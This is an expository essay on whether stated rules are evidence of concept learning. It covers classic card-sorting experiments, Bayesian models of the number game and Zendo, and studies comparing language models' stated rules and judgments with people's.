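# Stated hypotheses as evidence of concept learning in people and language models

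## What a stated hypothesis can be evidence of

Concept learning is learning from examples which things belong together. A child learns what the word "dog" covers this way, and a medical student learns to recognise broken bones by looking at X-rays of broken and unbroken ones. Psychologists have studied concept learning in the laboratory for more than a century, mostly with artificial materials, such as cards printed with coloured shapes, so that participants don't already know the answer. In many experiments, they also ask participants to state the rule. Researchers now ask language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to do the same.

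A learner who answers "it's the red ones" may be describing the rule they have been sorting by, or one they came up with only because somebody asked. The answer is the same in both cases, so an experimenter needs other evidence to tell which it was.

### The 81 cards

The classic version of the task comes from *A Study of Thinking* (1956), by the psychologists Bruner, Goodnow and Austin. One of their experiments used a deck of 81 cards, one for each combination of four attributes: the shape of the figures (cross, square or circle), their colour (green, red or black), the number of figures (one, two or three) and the number of borders around them (one, two or three).

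The experimenter secretly chooses a rule, such as "red figures". In the usual procedure, which McGlynn outlines in *Selection Strategies in Cooperative Group Concept Attainment*, the experimenter lays out the cards and points to one that fits the rule. The learner then picks other cards, is told "yes" or "no" for each, and tries to work out the rule.

A *concept* is a way of sorting cases into those that belong and those that do not. The *hidden rule* is the rule the experimenter uses to give feedback, and a *hypothesis* is the learner's current guess at that rule. A *stated rule* is a hypothesis the learner has put into words, during or after the task. The *extension* of a rule is the set of cases that fit it. For example, "red figures" has an extension of 27 cards and "red circles" has an extension of 9.

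This is a thin notion of a concept. Shea (2024), in *Concepts*, reserves the word for a mental representation that can take part in conscious thought, and uses "conceptions" for the information a person draws on when sorting things under it. The thin notion suits the card task because the experimenter can observe sorting. *A Study of Thinking* uses a similar notion: "To categorize is to render discriminably different things equivalent." If a man has the same bodily reaction to a siren, a piton coming loose on a climb and a reprimand from a superior, the book infers that he groups them as dangers, whether or not he can name the group.

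Differently worded rules can pick out the same items. On these cards, "red figures" and "figures that are neither green nor black" pick out the same 27, so no choice of card could show which rule a learner has in mind. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, treat such rules as identical. That is reasonable for scoring answers, but outside the laboratory the way people describe a category's members can differ from how they decide what belongs in it. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, give the example of dolphins and whales, which people often credit with many of the features of fish but still class as mammals.

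### Why examples do not settle the rule

Suppose the hidden rule is "red figures" and the experimenter first shows the learner a card with two red circles inside one border. The deck allows 255 rules that require one or more particular values, such as "red" or "two circles". A rule can ignore each of the four attributes or require one of its three values, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 combinations, minus the one that ignores everything. The first card leaves 15 of the 255, because a rule that fits it can require only values that card has.

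The learner next tries three red circles inside two borders and gets another yes. This rules out number and borders, leaving three possible rules: "red figures", "circles" and "red circles". The learner settles on "red circles" and checks it by trying the seven red circles that are left. All seven get a yes, but the same three rules remain possible, so the learner has become more confident without learning anything. Trying a red square would have ruled out at least one of them.

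Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, uses this pair of rules to show that somebody who looks only at red circles cannot find out that being a red circle is sufficient for a yes but not necessary. Klayman and Ha generalize this to any hidden rule that covers every case that fits the hypothesis and others besides. Trying cases that fit the hypothesis can then never produce the "no" that would refute it. The evidence against "red circles" is among the 72 other cards, where a yes on any of the 18 red squares and red crosses would refute it.

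Wason doubted that this happens often with the cards, because the learner can see the whole deck and the red squares and crosses may remind them of other possibilities. His 2-4-6 task, in which people look for a rule about triples of numbers, has no such reminders.

The count of 255 also understates how many rules the learner could consider, because it leaves out every complicated rule. If a rule can pick out any set of cards, 20 labelled cards still leave 2<sup>61</sup> ways to sort the remaining 61. The learner would need a label on every card to know exactly which cards the rule picks out, and even then the rule could be worded in different ways. Learners reach a single answer because they consider a handful of short rules and ignore the rest.

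As long as several rules fit the examples, an experimenter can reject a hypothesis without having chosen a rule. *Reduced information feedback on a selection concept learning task* (McGlynn and Schick, 1973) reports an experiment that used this. Thirty students worked with 64 cards, each showing a row of six plus or minus signs, and looked for rules that fixed three of the six signs. For half of the students there was no hidden rule. The experimenter answered each of their card choices by a formula meant to keep them from getting ahead by luck, never contradicted an earlier answer, and rejected every hypothesis until the student's choices had eliminated all but one of the 20 possible rules. These students needed an average of 6.15 card choices per problem, against 4.57 for the others. The two groups did not differ significantly on a questionnaire that covered, among other things, suspicion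 of deception.

### Three claims a stated rule may support

When a learner says "red figures", a researcher might take it as support for any of these:

- The learner can sort new cards correctly.
- The learner holds this particular hypothesis.
- This hypothesis produced the learner's choices.

They are easy to confuse because they usually all hold at once, but some can hold without the others. Suppose a learner, Mara, is shown cards printed with red ink that dries glossy and green and black inks that dry matt. She says yes to cards with glossy ink, without noticing that she is going by the gloss, and gets every new card right. When the experimenter asks for the rule at the end, she looks through the pile of "yes" cards, sees that they are all red, and says "red figures".

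Mara can sort new cards from this deck, and by the time she states the rule, she sincerely believes it is "red figures". But she formed that belief after making her choices, so it did not produce them. An experimenter could not tell this from her accuracy or from her statement, which is correct. The experimenter could find out by reprinting the deck in matt ink and watching her start to reject red cards. This test would have to come before asking her for the rule, because once Mara has said "red figures" aloud, she may begin to sort by it.

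A learner can also describe their choices accurately but be wrong about the concept. For example, a learner who believes the rule is "red circles" may say so and sort by it, but wrongly reject 18 of the 81 cards. They would get the other 63 right, or 78 percent. On a test made up only of circles, the same learner would score 100 percent.

Researchers ask for stated rules mainly because of results like that perfect score on circles. Accuracy cannot distinguish between rules that give the same answers on the cases tested, and "red figures" and "red circles" give the same answers on all 27 circles. A stated rule also applies to untested cards, so the experimenter can see where it differs from other possible rules and choose the next card accordingly. This helps even more in Wason's number task, where no test could include all of the infinitely many possible cases.

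Stated hypotheses can also reveal reasoning errors that can't be seen in a final score. McGlynn and Schick counted how often a student's hypothesis contradicted information the student already had. On average, about a fifth of stated hypotheses did, excluding the correct final answer. The share fell from a third on the first problem to 11 percent on the third, then rose slightly on the fourth. Forgetting does not obviously explain the contradictions, since the chosen cards stayed on the table, sorted into examples and non-examples. The contradictions would have been much harder to see if the students had only picked cards until they found the answer.

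Researchers can also infer a person's hypothesis from their pattern of choices instead of asking for it. Hislop (1970), in *Cue-Sampling Strategies and the Role of Verbal Hypotheses in Concept Identification*, grants that hypotheses inferred this way have a clear link to behaviour, and that simply asking people is an inadequate way to study the underlying process. He still thought it unwise to rely on inferred hypotheses alone. Researchers who never ask people for their hypotheses cannot study whether putting a rule into words changes how a person sorts, or whether people learn a concept differently when they can easily describe it.

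### Before the choice, after it, or at the end

Mara's case depended on when the experimenter asked, which varies a good deal between experiments. Hislop deliberately varied this timing. People sorted cards one at a time and heard after each whether they were right. Some had to state their rule before placing each card, and others afterwards.

A rule stated before the choice could have guided it. The experimenter can work out where the rule would put the card and check whether the learner puts it there. But asking for a rule may create one, since someone who would have gone by overall impression now has to come up with a rule and may feel bound to follow it. In Hislop's early experiments with complex cards, people who stated the rule first sorted less accurately than people who placed the card first. The order of the question changed the learning, so an experiment that asks for the rule first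 may not show how people sort when nobody asks them for a rule.

A rule stated after a choice cannot have altered that choice, though it may alter the next one. The learner may also have picked the rule to fit what they just did. In McGlynn and Schick's procedure, students stated a hypothesis after hearing about one card and before choosing another, so each statement could be a comment on the last choice or a plan for the next. The students also heard whether the hypothesis was right, which gave them information the cards alone would not have provided.

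The third possibility is to ask for hypotheses only after the whole task is over, as Clark Hull did in a 1920 experiment that Hislop describes. People learned to match nonsense syllables to Chinese symbols, and Hull asked for the general rule behind each syllable only after the last trial. They could usually pick the right syllable before they could state the rule, and Hull concluded that stating a rule takes more power of abstraction than recognising a case. Waiting leaves the learning undisturbed, but a person who went through five hypotheses will give only one, probably the last, which may be poor evidence about the early choices. There are also wider doubts about how well people can report on their own thinking.

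### Two ways a language model can learn from examples

A language model is a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Its developers have trained it to continue text, and it answers a question by producing one short piece of text at a time.

An experimenter can teach such a model a card rule through in-context learning or fine-tuning. For in-context learning, the experimenter writes labelled cards into the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. The prompt might list "two red circles, one border: yes" and a dozen more lines like it, and end with an unlabelled card. The model's weights don't change, and anything the model has learned lasts only while the examples remain in the prompt. Fine-tuning is further training on many labelled cards, which adjusts the weights to make correct labels more probable. Afterwards the model can label a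 new card with no examples in the prompt.

What a stated rule is evidence of depends on whether the model learned from examples in the prompt or from fine-tuning. If the examples are in the prompt, the model can derive a rule from them when asked, whatever process produced its earlier labels, much as Mara looked through her pile. After fine-tuning, the prompt may contain only the question. If the model then names the right rule, either the training enabled it to state that rule or it made a lucky guess, and repeating the test with other rules can make luck an unlikely explanation. Even so, the labels may have come from some other process that the training also produced.

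The timing of the question also matters for models, because each piece of text a model produces becomes part of the text it continues from. A rule can therefore affect the label only if the model writes the rule first. If the model writes the label first, the label can affect the rule.

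## Predicting judgments from hypotheses with probability

After two cards that fit the rule, both with red circles on them, the learner in the card task still had three candidates: "red figures", "circles" and "red circles". If the experimenter now holds up a red square and asks how likely it is to fit, the learner can give a sensible answer without settling on any of the three. Bayesian models of concept learning calculate such answers. In these models a learner holds many hypotheses at once, each with a probability, and the probability that a new case fits the rule is the sum of the probabilities of the hypotheses that include it.

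Researchers who build such models seldom ask people to state a rule. Instead, the researchers supply the hypotheses and check whether the model predicts people's judgments. Accurate predictions do not by themselves show that people had those hypotheses in mind.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The *prior*, P(h), is the probability a learner gives to hypothesis h before seeing any examples. The *likelihood*, P(X | h), is the probability of seeing the examples X if h is the hidden rule. Bayes' rule multiplies the two, then divides by the total over all hypotheses so that the results add up to 1. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of h once the learner has seen the examples:

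P(h | X) = P(X | h) P(h) ÷ Σ<sub>h′</sub> P(X | h′) P(h′)

To judge whether a new case y belongs, the learner adds up the posteriors of all the hypotheses that include it:

P(y belongs | X) = Σ<sub>h includes y</sub> P(h | X)

If the three card rules are equally probable, the red square gets a probability of 1/3, because only "red figures" includes it.

The likelihood depends on how the examples came about. When the learner picks the cards and the experimenter labels them, a rule either predicts all the labels or it doesn't, so its likelihood is 1 or 0. Examples can then eliminate rules, but only the priors can separate the rules that survive. Things change if somebody draws the examples at random from the concept. Under hypothesis h, each example then has probability 1/|h|, where |h| is the number of cases in the extension of h. For n independent draws:

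P(X | h) = (1/|h|)<sup>n</sup> if h includes every example, and 0 otherwise

This is the *size principle*, which favours small hypotheses over large ones, more strongly with each example. The learner who tried seven more red circles gained nothing from them, having picked them deliberately. But suppose the experimenter had drawn nine cards at random from those that fit, putting each one back, and all nine had shown red circles. "Red circles" covers 9 cards and "red figures" covers 27, so the draws would favour "red circles" by 3<sup>9</sup>, or nearly 20,000 to 1.

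Psychologists call a run like that a suspicious coincidence. *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the list Austin, Dallas, Houston. It could be a list of US cities, but most people would guess cities in Texas.

### The number game

The standard test of the size principle is the number game, which the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum described in his 1999 dissertation. A computer program produces numbers between 1 and 100 according to some rule. People see a few of these numbers and judge which others the program would produce.

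Say the program produces 16, 8, 2 and 64. "Powers of two from 2 to 64" covers 6 numbers and "even numbers to 100" covers 50. The probability of these four examples is (1/6)<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 1,296, under the first hypothesis and (1/50)<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 6.25 million, under the second. With equal priors, the odds favor powers of two by (50/6)<sup>4</sup>, or about 4,800 to 1.

A learner might well start out favouring even numbers, which are a more familiar category. If their prior is 10 to 1 for even numbers, every entry in the equal-priors column below shifts by a factor of ten:

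| Numbers seen | Odds with equal priors | Odds with a 10 to 1 prior for even numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.3 to 1 for powers of two | 1.2 to 1 for even numbers |
| 16, 8 | 69 to 1 for powers of two | 6.9 to 1 for powers of two |
| 16, 8, 2 | 579 to 1 for powers of two | 58 to 1 for powers of two |
| 16, 8, 2, 64 | 4,800 to 1 for powers of two | 480 to 1 for powers of two |

After one example, "even numbers" is still slightly more probable than "powers of two" because of its higher prior, but the second example makes "powers of two" more probable. The number 24 is even but not a power of two, so if these are the only two hypotheses, the probability that 24 belongs to the concept is the posterior of "even numbers". With the 10 to 1 prior, it falls from 55 percent after one example to 0.2 percent after four.

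People are less sure than that. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) reports that people who have seen all four numbers rate the other powers of two as almost certain and odd numbers such as 23 as very unlikely, but still find 24 plausible.

A larger dataset, published by Bigelow and Piantadosi in 2016, also suggests that people follow the size principle only loosely. It contains yes-or-no judgments from 606 people on 255 sets of one to four numbers. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that people's answers fit the smallest available hypothesis better as the number of examples grew, though less consistently than a Bayesian model's answers did. In *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) measured the distance between people's answers and a Bayesian model's on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The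 distance was 0.36 for their standard model and 0.33 for a version without the size principle, so the principle did not improve the fit.

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, tried to improve Tenenbaum's model by fitting it to part of the same data. On held-out number sets, the original model's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.66. Fitting the prior of every hypothesis raised the correlation only to 0.67. Fitting the likelihoods as well, so that a hypothesis no longer had to give all its members equal probability, raised it to 0.78. That version had more than half a million adjustable values, so its fit reveals little about what people do instead, but it suggests that the original model's errors come more from the likelihood than from the prior.

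Another difficulty is that Bayes' rule can't give weight to a hypothesis that hasn't occurred to the learner. In one of their examples, the numbers shown are 66 and 78. Tenenbaum's model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05, but people mostly passed over the multiples of 6 and answered more as if the rule were even numbers. They may have thought of "multiples of 6" and found it unconvincing, but many of them probably never noticed that both numbers are divisible by 6.

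### Hypotheses from a language model

Tenenbaum's model has 5,084 hypotheses, most of them intervals such as "20 to 30". A person is unlikely to consider that many, and the list still leaves out every rule that the modeller didn't think of. Ellis replaced the list with hypotheses suggested by a language model.

The language model, OpenAI's Codex, receives the example numbers and a few sample concepts, such as "The number is even", and completes a sentence about the new concept. Repeating this produces up to 100 hypotheses in English. Codex then translates each hypothesis into a short computer program, which is run on the numbers 1 to 100 to find the ones that fit the hypothesis (its extension). The likelihood is calculated using the size principle, with a small allowance for examples outside the extension.

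The prior comes from people's judgments. A separate program turns each sentence C into a list of 384 numbers, φ(C), that roughly captures its meaning. The prior is then

p(C) ∝ exp(θ · φ(C))

where θ is a list of 384 weights. Ellis chose the weights that brought the final votes as close as possible to people's ratings, and tested them on ratings left out of the fitting. Another adjustable value, the temperature T, softens the verdict by raising each hypothesis's weight to the power 1/T. A temperature of 4, for example, would turn odds of 4,800 to 1 into 8.3 to 1 and make 24 plausible again.

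With 50 to 100 proposals and the fitted prior, the model came very close to the average ratings of Tenenbaum's eight participants. It did noticeably worse when the hypotheses were snippets of computer code instead of English sentences, even with a fitted prior. It also did badly when Codex proposed concepts without seeing the numbers. Eight people and eight sets of examples provide little data for fitting about 400 values, and Ellis went on to a far larger experiment.

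Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman published that experiment in 2016. In it, 1,596 people tried to work out what made a shape "wudsy". In each of 25 rounds they saw between one and five shapes of various sizes and colours, picked the ones they thought were wudsy, and then learned the answer. The experiment used 112 hidden rules, from "circle or blue" to "same shape as a yellow object". Ellis modelled the first 15 rounds, with GPT-4 as the proposer. The model accounted for 81 percent of the variance in people's answers on sequences of shapes not used to fit it, while GPT-4 on its own did much worse.

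Ellis then invented two more rules, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour", and tested them on 16 new people. The model correctly predicted that people would learn the first after two rounds. It predicted four rounds for the second, but people needed three. A rival Bayesian model that built hypotheses from 28 logical components could not learn either rule because it could not express them.

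### Zendo and fuzzy rules

Participants in the number game are given examples, whereas players of the board game Zendo make their own. They look for a hidden rule about arrangements of blocks by building arrangements and being told whether each one fits. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues, 2024) models an earlier experiment by Bramley and colleagues, in which participants saw one arrangement that fit the rule, built seven of their own with feedback, and then judged eight new ones, half of which fit. They got 5.26 out of 8 right on average, where guessing would give 4.

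The model keeps a small pool of rules in English. After each result, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the rules that explain the results worst and leaves the best ones alone. Another language model turns the rules into code so that the model can check them against the blocks. The prior favours rules with fewer words. To choose the next arrangement, the model considers several that a language model suggests and takes the one whose result should separate the rules in the pool best. This last step mattered a good deal. The model scored 6.55 out of 8 with it, 5.84 when it built arrangements at random, and 4.72 when the language model made the choice alone. (The game has since lent its name to ZendoWorld, an environment for studying how language models test rules.)

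A score of 6.55 is well above people's. The researchers came much closer to people by letting the rules be fuzzy. A single contradicting result eliminates a hard rule. A fuzzy rule, such as "birds fly", is only mostly true, so a contradiction makes it less probable without eliminating it. A follow-up, *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026), assumes that an arrangement gets a "yes" about 70 percent of the time if it satisfies the rule and about 10 percent of the time if it doesn't. An unexpected "no" then lowers a rule's probability by only a factor of three relative to a rival that predicted the "no", because the rule gave that result a probability of 0.3 and the rival gave it 0.9.

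With fuzzy rules, the 2024 model scored 5.35, close to the human average. It explained 57 percent of the variation in people's accuracy across the ten hidden rules, counting arrangements that fit a rule separately from those that didn't. With hard rules, it explained 10 percent. The fuzzy version explained only 35 percent of the variation in individual judgments.

The researchers suggest that people consider fuzzy rules even though the rules in the game are exact. That would make sense, since few regularities outside games are exact. But people may also hold exact rules and sometimes slip, or disagree with one another, and a model that allows for noise would fit those judgments too. Slips alone probably don't explain the result. Under some hidden rules, people did better on arrangements that fit the rule, and under others they did better on arrangements that didn't. The fuzzy model predicted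 the direction of this difference correctly for almost every rule, while the exact model did not. Adding random slips to exact rules would shrink such differences without reversing them. Disagreement between people is harder to exclude, because the model predicts group averages.

### Language models as learners

Ellis used language models to suggest hypotheses. Other researchers have tested language models as learners and compared them with people. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current models.

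Bazigaran and Sohn gave the 255 number sets to OpenAI's o1-mini and asked about every number from 1 to 100. After a single example, such as 15, people tended to accept some nearby numbers and some multiples of 5, while o1-mini accepted hardly anything but 15. With four examples, o1-mini's answers matched the Bayesian model's about as closely as people's did. The version of the model that best matched o1-mini was the worst match for people. It ignores priors and uses only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood. This would explain o1-mini's answers after one example, since the hypothesis under which 15 is most probable contains only 15.

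Padmanabhan and colleagues tested five other models against the same human data and found almost the opposite fault. When asked for a yes or no, the models mostly answered yes too often. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, answered yes to 85 percent of the questions, compared with 24 percent for people. Four of the five models showed no clear preference for smaller hypotheses as examples accumulated, and OpenAI's GPT-4o showed only a slight one.

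The researchers then added properties of the numbers to the prompt, for instance that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two. With this list, GPT-4o's answers followed nearly the same pattern as people's. It could already identify such properties without the list, since it answered direct questions about them almost perfectly. Its answers also improved when the prompt included two worked examples, each giving an answer and then the rule behind it. Candidate rules in the text evidently changed GPT-4o's judgments, so a rule it writes down before answering may be a poor guide to how it judges when it answers straight away.

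The same problem affects the rules that Loo, Pavlick and Feiman collected from GPT-4 in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025). They gave GPT-4 the wudsy task in text form. On the 34 hidden rules that concern only a shape's own features, GPT-4 labelled 98.7 percent of the shapes in the last quarter of the task correctly, compared with 93.2 percent for people. In a second experiment, they asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each new set. Its labels matched the stated rule 96.3 percent of the time.

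Loo and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that the rule and the labels come from the same source. But GPT-4 wrote the rule first and could simply have applied it. Its accuracy also fell to 93.4 percent when it had to state rules, much as Hislop's participants sorted complex cards less accurately when they stated a rule first. GPT-4 may well have labelled differently when it wasn't asked for a rule.

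The stated rules were also less accurate than the labels. The researchers counted a stated rule as a match if it accounted for every known label. At the end of the task, GPT-4's rule matched only 44.1 percent of these 34 hidden rules. Some matches were oddly worded. For "circle or blue", GPT-4 gave a rule that amounts to "blue, or a yellow or green circle", which picks out the same objects. For "blue or small", it gave "small triangle or rectangle", which was not a match because it accounted for only 70 percent of the labels. GPT-4 matched none of the 78 hidden rules that depend on the other shapes in the set, such as "same colour as another object".

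### From a good fit to a hypothesis in the mind

Under one rule, a shape was wudsy if it was the largest in the set and also blue. People made mistakes that fit a different rule, "the largest blue shape", and the leading hypothesis in Ellis's model was a sentence expressing that rule. Ellis suggests that people had learned it too. This is a reasonable guess, but GPT-4 wrote the sentence, not the participants. Ellis fitted the prior to people's choices without asking them to state a rule, and counts this as an advantage of the method.

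A sentence can predict a person's judgments even if the person never thought of it. They may have used a different wording that picks out the same things, or no wording at all. For example, someone who looks for the blue objects and then picks the biggest will make the same choices as someone who has formulated the rule "pick the biggest blue object."

Averaging can also hide differences between people. Suppose half of a group is certain the rule is "powers of two" and the other half is certain it is "even numbers". The group will accept 24 half the time. A model of a single learner who gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 predicts this perfectly, even though nobody in the group is unsure. Most of the fits above are to averages over roughly eight to two dozen people.

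Models that contain no list of hypotheses can also fit people's judgments as well or better. Loo and colleagues trained Gemma-7B, a small language model from Google, on people's wudsy answers, including their mistakes. The trained model accounted for 84.8 percent of the variance in people's answers to new sequences of shapes. Lake and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate Tenenbaum's model and then trained it further on people's answers in the number game. Its predictions correlated with people's at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the model it had started from. The researchers could describe many of its answers as a mixture of rules such as "even numbers" and "ending in 6", but nothing in the network had to correspond to those rules.

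One result favours the models built on explicit hypotheses. Ellis's model correctly predicted that people would quickly learn the majority-colour rule, a rule unlike any in the data behind its prior. Training Gemma on people's answers barely changed its behaviour on the same rule. A model that can express a new rule may predict how people will handle it without data from people on that rule.

Bayesian modellers answer doubts about what goes on in the mind by saying that their account describes the problem the learner is solving and what a good solution would be, and leaves open the steps the learner takes. Similarly, the equations of motion can predict where a fielder will run to catch a ball although the fielder solves no equations. Ellis notes that most Bayesian models of concept learning are of this kind. The reply is sound, but a researcher who relies on it can't also use a good fit to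 show that a learner held a particular hypothesis, let alone that the hypothesis produced the learner's choices.

The reply also doesn't cover the newer models, whose builders do make claims about the steps people go through. Ellis proposes that people come up with a limited number of candidate hypotheses and then reweigh them against the examples. Ellis treats English as a stand-in for whatever inner language people think in, and doesn't claim that the candidates are mentally represented as English sentences.

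Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues have more direct evidence about the steps. The order of the examples affects people's judgments, although it makes no difference in exact Bayesian calculation, where the likelihoods multiply to the same result in any order. People who see 30, 31, 33, 24, 21, 36 and 39 in that order settle on numbers around 30 and keep that hypothesis. If 31 comes second to last, they settle on multiples of 3 and disregard the 31. A model that keeps only a small pool of hypotheses and revises it after each example shows the same effect. First impressions influence people more when they have to memorise other numbers at the same time, and the model reproduces this if the researchers cut its pool from 70 hypotheses to 20.

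These results support the idea that people work with a few candidate hypotheses at a time. They don't show that the hypotheses are in words, and the researchers doubt that their model describes fast inferences that people can't put into words.

That would require comparing the model's sentences with people's own, as researchers have since done with rules elicited for grid puzzles. Piantadosi and his colleagues asked participants in their wudsy experiment to describe the rules they were using, but did not analyse the descriptions, which were generally much vaguer than the rules people seemed to be applying.

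## Comparing people's stated rules with their choices

Clark Hull's participants in 1920 could usually pick the right syllable for a Chinese symbol before they could state the rule behind it. Many psychologists took such results to mean that people can sort by a rule they have never put into words, but Hull's participants may have been following a different rule, which they could have stated if asked in time. For example, someone who believes the rule is "red circles" when the hidden rule is "red figures" still sorts 78 percent of the 81 cards correctly. If the experimenter asks for the rule only at the end and marks "red circles" as wrong, this person will seem to sort well without being able to say why.

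In a 1961 experiment by Manis and Barnes, participants guessed whether airplane insignia belonged to friendly or enemy planes. Some learned to tell the insignia apart without being able to say how, and then sorted new, related insignia better than their stated principles would have allowed. Manis and Barnes concluded that people can generalise without any insight they can put into words. Hislop (1967), in *Verbal Control and the Descriptive Completeness of Rules in Concept-Identification Tasks*, objects that these people may have used unrecorded rules that partly overlapped with the right one.

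To rule this out, an experimenter has to collect a rule for every choice, work out how many cards each rule would sort correctly, and compare the total with the person's score. Psychologists in the 1960s needed several attempts to do this properly.

### Verplanck's trading cards

In *Unaware of where's awareness*, Verplanck (1962) assumed that stating a rule is a habit like any other, so an experimenter should be able to strengthen it with praise, separately from the sorting it is supposed to guide. He and Stuart Oskamp gave students 110 children's trading cards to place on the left or the right. Cards with one object belonged on the right, and cards with two or more belonged on the left. The students looked at each card, stated the rule they were following, and then placed the card.

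For one group, the experimenter said "right" or "wrong" based on where the student put the card. For another, the experimenter judged only the rule the student stated. Once a student had given ten correct answers in a row, the experimenter also began to say "wrong" after four of every ten correct answers. The table covers the last 50 of the 100 cards that followed. A rule counts as correct if it would sort every card correctly, however the student worded it.

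| What the experimenter judged | Stated a correct rule | Placed the card correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The placement | 48.4% | 71.8% |
| The stated rule | 94.2% | 76.8% |

In each group, students did better on whichever the experimenter judged, the rules or the placements. Verplanck concluded that feedback had made the two diverge, so that a student "does not carry out his intentions." Rilling later repeated the first group's procedure and got much the same result, with 57.1 percent of rules and 72.8 percent of placements correct.

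Dulany and O'Connell reran the main experiment in 1963 and, as Hislop recounts, found that nearly half the cards were ambiguous. A girl holding a doll, for example, could count as one object or two, so a student could follow the correct rule and still put the card on the side the experimenter considered wrong. Ambiguous cards could account for much of the gap between stated rules and choices in the group that stated correct rules 94.2 percent of the time.

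The other fault was in the arithmetic, which ignored that a wrong rule still puts about half the cards in the right place. In the group judged on placement, students stated a wrong rule on 51.6 percent of the cards. If half of those cards were still placed correctly, that adds 25.8 points to the remaining 48.4, for an expected score of 74.2 percent. The students scored 71.8 percent, so these correct placements would account for the whole 23-point gap between their placements and their stated rules.

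Dulany and O'Connell corrected for both faults in their own data and still found that students placed 73.7 percent of the cards correctly, while the students' stated rules predicted 62.7 percent. They called the difference non-significant. But according to Hislop, their statistical test was weak, so its failure to confirm an 11-point gap is poor evidence that there is no gap. They also counted each stated rule as either perfect or no better than a coin toss, although many wrong rules fall somewhere in between.

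Schwartz (1966) calculated a separate score for each rule and found that predicted and actual scores agreed closely, with correlations between 0.883 and 0.969. But Schwartz had told the participants that their goal was to find the correct rule and that they would make no mistakes once they followed it. People who are told this will probably try to sort by a rule. Hislop makes a similar complaint about other experiments of the time, which used simple materials, let people take as long as they liked, and asked for the rule before the choice.

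Neither of Dulany and O'Connell's corrections obviously explains another of Verplanck's observations. The experimenter said "right" to a student's rule five times in a row, then rejected it until the student stated a new one, and repeated this until the student had gone through four rules. After that, the feedback depended only on where the student placed the cards, and correct placements followed a rule unlike any the student had stated. Students eventually placed every card correctly, but the rules they gave still resembled the four old ones. Those rules can't have produced perfect sorting. However, the students may not have been reporting very carefully by then, since their stated rules no longer affected the feedback.

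### Hislop's cartoon animals

Hislop designed an experiment with clear cards and exact predictions, and gave people little encouragement to sort by rules. Thirty-one students sorted 100 cards of cartoon animals. A card belonged in category B if it showed two or more animals of the same species, and in category A otherwise, with 50 cards in each. The cards also differed in many irrelevant ways, such as colour, clothing, lettering and whether some animals were upside down. To check that the hidden rule was unambiguous, Hislop first gave it to six graduate students, who together misplaced only 2 cards out of 600.

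The participants saw each card through a small window and pressed a button for A or B as fast as they could. They heard whether they were right and received a plastic chip if they were. Then, with the card out of sight, they stated the rule they had used.

Hislop scored each stated rule by applying it to the whole deck. He took "dogs go in A" to mean that every card with a dog goes in A and every other card goes in B. He reports that this rule would sort 41 of the 100 cards correctly, so someone who always used it should do a little worse than someone who guesses. The figure of 41 seems to be a mistake, because Hislop also reports that 25 cards show dogs and that 12 of those belong in A. The rule would then sort 12 cards with dogs and 37 cards without dogs correctly, or 49 in all. Another person scored the rules for 440 trials and agreed almost perfectly with Hislop, so the mistake probably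 didn't affect the results.

Wrong rules can also do much better than chance. "More than two animals go in B" sorts 82% of the cards correctly, and "cards with writing go in B" sorts 59%. Someone who gave the writing rule for ten cards and the animal rule for the next ten should get about 14 of the 20 cards right (5.9 + 8.2). If they got 18 right, they were probably using something they hadn't mentioned.

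Twenty-two of the students learned the task, meaning they sorted eight cards in a row correctly within the first 75. Hislop's strictest comparison used only trials on which a student gave one of 55 common, unambiguous rules. It excluded guesses and choices that contradicted the rule the student gave for them.

| | Sorted correctly | Predicted from their rules |
|---|---|---|
| 22 students who learned | 72.2% | 58.9% |
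| 9 students who did not | 52.6% | 53.5% |

The students who learned sorted much more accurately than their stated rules could explain, so those rules had left out something that helped them sort. Hislop calls such rules *descriptively incomplete* because they don't mention every cue the learner used.

Part of the gap could come from the way Hislop divided the students. A person who guesses has about a one in eight chance of getting eight in a row right somewhere in 75 cards, so the group that learned may include a few people who were just lucky. Luck would raise their sorting scores without improving the rules they stated. But luck can't explain the whole gap, because the average over all 31 students still shows a gap of about nine points.

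Hislop considered another explanation, that he had read the rules too broadly. Students nearly always named something on the card they had just seen. A student who says "dogs go in A" after a card with a dog may not mean that everything else goes in B. So Hislop scored each rule again, using only the cards with the feature it named. On this reading, "dogs go in A" gets 12 of 25 cards right, or 48 percent. The average prediction for the students who learned rose from 58.9 to 62.5 percent, still well below the 72.2 percent they achieved. The rise suggests that students chose their rules to suit the card, since the rules worked better on cards like the one they had just seen than on the whole deck.

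### Rules that match every choice

The stated rule agreed with the choice on 98.2 percent of all trials. Dulany and O'Connell had treated such agreement as a sign that people sort by testing hypotheses. Hislop's students show how people can nearly always state a rule that matches their choice without using that rule to sort.

Suppose a student presses A because a card shows only one animal. When the experimenter asks for the rule, the student remembers that the animal was a dog and says "dogs go in A". The next card shows a single cat, so the student presses A again and says "cats go in A". Each stated rule matches the choice it explains, but the student chose by the number of animals both times. Putting single animals in A sorts 61 percent of this deck correctly, while the rules about dogs and cats may do no better than guessing.

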